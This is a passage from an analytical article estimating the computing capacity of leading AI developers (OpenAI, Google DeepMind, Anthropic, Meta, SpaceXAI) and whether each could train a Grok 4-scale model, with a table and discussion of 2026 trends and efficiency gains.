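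Judging a developer by its largest site can be badly misleading, as Google's case shows. In the mid-2026 edition of Epoch's timeline, no site assigned to Google DeepMind would exceed about 330,000 H100e by the end of 2026. At an MFU of 20%, a site of that size would take almost six months to complete a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all use or own a larger site, so a ranking by largest site would put Google last, even though it was probably first or second by total computing at the end of 2025.

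The largest training runs in 2027 may be too big for today's sites. In November 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest run in two years could use about 2.5 million H100e if the trend continued. Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million. Some planned sites could be large enough by then, but a developer without one would have to combine several sites for a run that size.

### Which developers clear the bar

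At the end of 2025, all five developers that Epoch AI tracks could have completed a training run as large as Grok 4's. The table uses Epoch's central estimates of each developer's computing capacity and assumes a 90-day run at 20% MFU.

| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | Share needed for 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Share needed for 2 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 9% | 37% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 10% | 41% |
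| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 14% | 55% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% | 65% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 26% | 106% |

The result in the middle column holds easily despite the uncertainty. Even at the low end of the column's 90% range, every developer would have needed less than 30% of its chips. None of them had to join several sites either, because by January 2026 each had at least one site with more than the required 162,000 H100e, though Meta had only just brought enough of its Prometheus site into operation.

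The last column is much less certain. SpaceXAI would have needed a longer run, a higher MFU or more chips. Meta's lab could have managed it only by putting most of its computing into one run. At the low end of the estimated range for Meta, even the whole fleet would have been slightly too small.

The rankings are less certain than the conclusions about Grok 4. If the errors in Epoch AI's estimates are independent, the square-root rule gives OpenAI about a 61% chance of having had more compute than DeepMind and about a 92% chance of having had more than Anthropic, although the ranges for OpenAI and Anthropic overlap. Epoch calls OpenAI's lead over Anthropic almost certain, partly because OpenAI raised about 50% more money in 2025. SpaceXAI was probably fifth. Epoch first estimated that it had 600,000 to 700,000 H100e and has since published central estimates of 615,000 and 635,000, all well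 below its estimates for the other four.

In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI says it believes these five developers had the most computing in 2025 and 2026, but it has covered only U.S. companies so far because it knows that part of the industry better. A Chinese developer's absence from the table is therefore not evidence that it couldn't do a large training run.

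### What changed during 2026

No equally careful estimate exists for late 2026, but Anthropic appears to have been catching up with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. On these figures, Anthropic's spending has risen from about 45% of OpenAI's in 2025 to roughly 80%.

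At $1.50 to $2.50 per H100e-hour, the range Epoch used for Anthropic in 2024, $10 billion a quarter would pay for 1.8 to 3.0 million H100e. Counting chips by site gives a similar minimum. Epoch lists Anthropic as the only user of New Carlisle, Colossus 1 and Amazon's Madison and Ridgeland sites, which together have about 1.8 million H100e if Madison's expansion opened in September as projected. Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2 and many chips from Google and other clouds, so its total is probably above 2 million. About a third of that fleet would be enough for a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

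Outside forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May gave OpenAI and Anthropic 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. If they are right, it is now unclear which company has more capacity. OpenAI's memo compares its own plan for 30 GW by 2030 with Anthropic's 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027. OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027 is a fairer comparison.

SpaceXAI may have moved the other way, because it has rented out so much of its compute. At the price per H100e that Google pays, SpaceXAI's contracts with Google, Anthropic and Reflection would cover about 1.27 million H100e, including the 280,000 at Colossus 1. If all the other rented chips are at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI keeps roughly 500,000 of that site's 1,475,000 H100e, fewer than it had a year earlier. This estimate could be far off, because prices may differ between contracts. Still, 500,000 H100e is three times what a run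 like Grok 4's needs, and SpaceXAI could do 2 × 10^27 FLOP in about four months if it used them all.

### Enough computing, but no frontier model

A developer with far too little compute can't train a frontier model from scratch. With 5,000 H100e at an MFU of 20%, a run the size of Grok 4's would take eight years. But having enough compute doesn't guarantee that a developer will produce a frontier model. Meta had a cluster of 100,000 H100s by the end of 2024, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 of them, and it never released the resulting model, Llama 4 Behemoth.

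Finishing the largest run doesn't guarantee the best model either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments didn't find it much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked improvements in training methods that other developers had made.

Developers find those improvements through experiments, so they need more compute than the final run uses. Ninety days on 162,000 H100e is the same chip time as a full year on 40,000. Final runs took 10 to 23% of research and development spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If they take the same share of chip time, a developer needs 170,000 to 400,000 H100e for a full year to produce a model like Grok 4 in the usual way. The five large American developers had that much at the end of 2025, but some of them also had many customers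 to serve. A newcomer that rents 162,000 H100e for three months could complete the final run but, without the experiments, still end up with a mediocre model.

### Doing the same with less

Better training methods also lower the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If this requirement halved every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, a developer could match Grok 4 in January 2027, 18 months after its release, with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^26. At an MFU of 20%, that would take 57,000 H100e for 90 days instead of 162,000, or 49 MW of IT power instead of 138 MW at Colossus 2's ratio. Horinger's 81,000 H100e, probably too few to repeat Grok 4's training run, would then be enough to match the model's abilities.

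Developers behind the frontier seem to catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months. The open developers may have used more compute than before or learned from the output of closed models, so this lag doesn't directly measure falling compute needs. But four months is short compared with the time it takes to build a large data center.

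The leading developers can use the same improvements on larger runs, so more efficient training doesn't necessarily let a small developer catch up. How much compute a developer needs depends on which question the analyst is asking. The FLOP needed to train one of the best models of its time has probably risen since Grok 4. But the FLOP needed to build a model with a particular dangerous ability that already exists falls each year, so a site that was too small in 2025 may be large enough by 2027 without adding any chips.
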